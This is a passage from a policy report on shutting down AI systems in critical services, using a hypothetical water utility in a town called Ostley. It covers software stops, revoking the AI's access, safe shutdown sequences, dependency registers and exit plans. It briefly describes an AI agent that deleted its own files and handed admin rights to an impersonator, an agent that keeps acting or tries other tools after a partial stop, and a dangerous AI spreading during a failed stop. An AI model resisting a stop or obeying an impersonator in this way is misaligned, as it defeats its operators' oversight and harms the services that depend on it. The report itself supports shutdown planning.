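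Practice is a fairly small burden by comparison. Suppose Ostley's utility has 12 operators, and each schedules the pumps by hand for one eight-hour shift every three months. That is 384 hours a year, about a fifth of one full-time job, and the operators would be on duty anyway. The main drawbacks are less efficient pumping and a slightly higher risk of mistakes. Some of the shifts should fall on days of high demand, since a method that works in March may fail in a July heatwave.

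Practice helps only if there are still workers to do it. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career paths for essential jobs could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is imminent. Price proposes a reserve of critical workers. A shared reserve might suit small utilities that cannot each keep a spare team, but it would respond more slowly than on-site staff. Utilities would also compete for the same people if a shutdown hit every utility in a region on the same day.

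### Stopping the AI without closing the building

In the worked network, a software command that stops only the AI's machines spares the ambulance computers without anyone having to move them. If the command works four times in five, and officials close the hall whenever it fails, the expected damage is 10 plus a one-in-five chance of another 30, or 16. Officials would then need to be 8% sure of the danger before shutting down the AI, compared with 5% if dispatch had its own building and 20% if they could only close the halls. An imperfect software stop therefore provides most of the benefit of a separate building, provided the failed attempt doesn't give a dangerous AI time to spread.

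An AI agent that uses other software is harder to stop than a single model. Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Interrupting the agent at any one of these places may not stop it completely. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the operator blocks one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

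Perez also points out that a model can act only through ordinary software that holds the necessary passwords. Ostley's utility could revoke the AI's access to the pump controls in seconds, whatever the model produced next. The utility has to give the AI its own account from the start, because revoking a login shared with the billing system and the night staff would lock them out too.

Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their permission to run. AI running on these chips would stop by default, which helps if officials are slow to agree on a shutdown. But a missed renewal would shut down a hospital's AI by accident, so any essential service would need a working fallback before using such chips.

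Anything that can stop an AI also gives attackers and pranksters a way to cause trouble. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe stop. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Perez also describes an AI agent that deleted its own files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

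One remedy is to require more authority for larger stops. California's rules for oil refineries let any employee recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit can order one. Ostley's night operator could be allowed to switch the pumps off AI control, while closing the server hall would require two officials and a verified order. Good fallbacks also reduce the damage from a false stop. If the utility can switch to scheduling its pumps by hand within minutes, an attacker gains little by shutting off the AI.

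### Why the order of a shutdown matters

A refinery holds materials under heat and pressure, and cutting the power abruptly can cause the explosion or toxic leak operators wanted to prevent, so engineers plan the order of a shutdown in advance. Perez explains that several layers of protection back each other up: an operator who responds to an alarm, automatic valves, relief systems and physical barriers. Many plants use valves that move to their safe position when they lose power or a signal, so a failure in the shutdown system also stops the plant.

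The shutdown sequence should end in a safe state, and stopping the machine is not enough to ensure that, as the rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled towards the town. The derailment and fire killed 47 people.

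Each step probably looked safe to the person who took it, since the train was stationary and, later, the fire was out. But a safe state has to last without power or attention for as long as nobody is there. If Ostley's pumps keep their last settings after the AI stops, the town may be safe for an hour but not overnight.

In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stranded train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Treating a missing signal this way would also suit equipment that takes instructions from an AI. Pumps that lose contact with the AI should switch to a timetable that engineers have already checked, instead of repeating the last instruction indefinitely.

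A shutdown can let some work finish if halting it midway would be more dangerous. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing.

For a planned decommissioning in Ostley, a sensible order might be:

1. Staff schedule the pumps by hand while the AI is still available as a check.
2. The utility stops giving the AI new tasks and cancels any instructions still waiting to run.
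3. The utility revokes the AI's access to the pump controls and saves its logs somewhere the AI cannot reach.
4. The AI company stops the model, and the server halls reduce their power use at the pace agreed with the grid operator.
5. Engineers check that the AI has stopped and that the pumps, ambulances and hospital are still working.

In an emergency, the operator would first revoke the AI's access, and the pumps would run on a fixed timetable until staff could take over. This works only if someone has already written the timetable.

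Perez suggests limiting what an AI can make irreversible. For example, a bank could briefly hold large transfers before they become final, and a utility could keep deleted files recoverable. This gives people time to cancel what a dangerous system has started. Delay would be a bad rule for actions that must be immediate, such as disconnecting a faulty power line.

### Recording who depends on what

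Officials need a register of dependencies to work out which connections they can cut with the least damage, although the register doesn't change the network itself. It should include details that New York's inventory may omit, such as how soon a service would stop without its AI, and it should cover shared buildings and power supplies. Americans for Responsible Innovation has mapped how the AI sector and other critical sectors depend on each other. That map is useful for deciding which regulators should talk to one another, but shutting down a particular model requires a map of individual services and buildings.

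Questionnaires will miss dependencies that nobody knows about, as British phone companies discovered with telecare alarms. Planned outages are a more direct test. Google's internal service Chubby, on which many of its other systems rely, failed so rarely that engineers began to build systems that could not work without it. According to *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, the company responded by deliberately taking Chubby down for short periods, which exposed unsafe dependencies soon after engineers added them, while they were still easy to fix. A water utility could do the same with its AI for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with experienced staff standing by.

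A register costs little compared with a new building, but it goes out of date quickly and would give an attacker a valuable list of targets. Each operator could hold its own detailed records, with regulators keeping only what they need to plan a shutdown. Officials should also have a paper copy in case the shutdown disables their own computers.

### Exit plans and how they fail under stress

Financial regulation offers two models for planning a withdrawal. After the 2008 crisis, regulators required large banks to prepare resolution plans, which explain how the authorities could wind up a failing bank while payments and other critical functions continue. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions. A firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and operations to them,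 and test the plan. Its contract must also include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

An AI shutdown requires both kinds of plan. The owner of Ostley's server hall needs something like a resolution plan to keep dispatch running while the AI shuts down. The water utility needs an exit strategy because it is about to lose its supplier.

A written plan may not work, and officials may not use it even if it would. In April 2016, American regulators found that five of the eight largest domestic banks still lacked credible resolution plans, years after the banks had begun writing them. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, later concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative.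 Officials may avoid a plan they have never used if a more familiar option is available, but there may be no such option when an AI system has to be shut down.

DORA's transition period helps when a firm changes supplier for commercial reasons, but an emergency shutdown would remove the old service immediately. British bank regulators ask firms to plan separately for a "stressed exit", such as one after a supplier's failure, which is closer to an emergency shutdown.

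Exit plans can also fail when many customers leave a supplier at once, even if each plan worked in a test. Suppose one supplier handles 40% of all requests to AI models, and its rivals can each serve 10% more than they do now. If that supplier shuts down, the rivals, which handle the other 60%, can take on only another 6 percentage points, or 15% of the displaced requests. Regulators could reduce the harm by deciding in advance which services get the spare capacity first, as grid operators do with electricity.

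Organisations outside finance have begun to get similar advice. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, urges organisations to plan for a shutdown. Between July and September 2026, members of Congress introduced three bills on stopping or controlling AI. Microsoft already asks developers, in its internal AI standard, to describe how to turn a feature off and how long the change takes to reach every user. A utility could ask its suppliers for the same figure.

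Perez proposes binding every company whose help a shutdown requires to a plan before the AI goes into service. Voluntary cooperation can be fragile. Security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". In Ostley, the landlord, the AI company, the utility and the county could write their duties into the lease and the supply contracts.

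Operators would then have to rehearse the shutdown plan. SANS and E-ISAC call it critical to practise cutting remote access and separating control systems from other networks. They also advise grid companies to prepare to run the grid as smaller, separate islands in case some equipment can't be repaired quickly. The plan should also set conditions for switching the AI back on.

### Paying for it during the build-out

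In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues recommend that the United States apply established practice for managing risky digital technology to the AI in its critical infrastructure. They address this to every branch of federal and state government, and to companies and non-governmental organisations. They argue that AI investment now has enough momentum to cover the extra cost of resilience, but that this opportunity will not last long.

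This is convincing for new data centres, where separate power feeds and breakers would add little to a very large budget. It is less convincing for a small water utility, which receives none of that investment and may be buying its first AI tool to save money. The OT Cyber Coalition, which held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, also wants operational resilience to become a central aim of American AI policy. It addresses its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, which could pay for work that small operators cannot afford.

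Local authorities have some bargaining power too, but mostly before construction, because a developer that still needs planning permission and a grid connection has good reason to accept conditions. In Ostley, before the substation was connected to the server hall, the county could have asked the AI company to pay for the hospital's second power line. Once the hall is running and houses the ambulance computers, the county has much less to offer.
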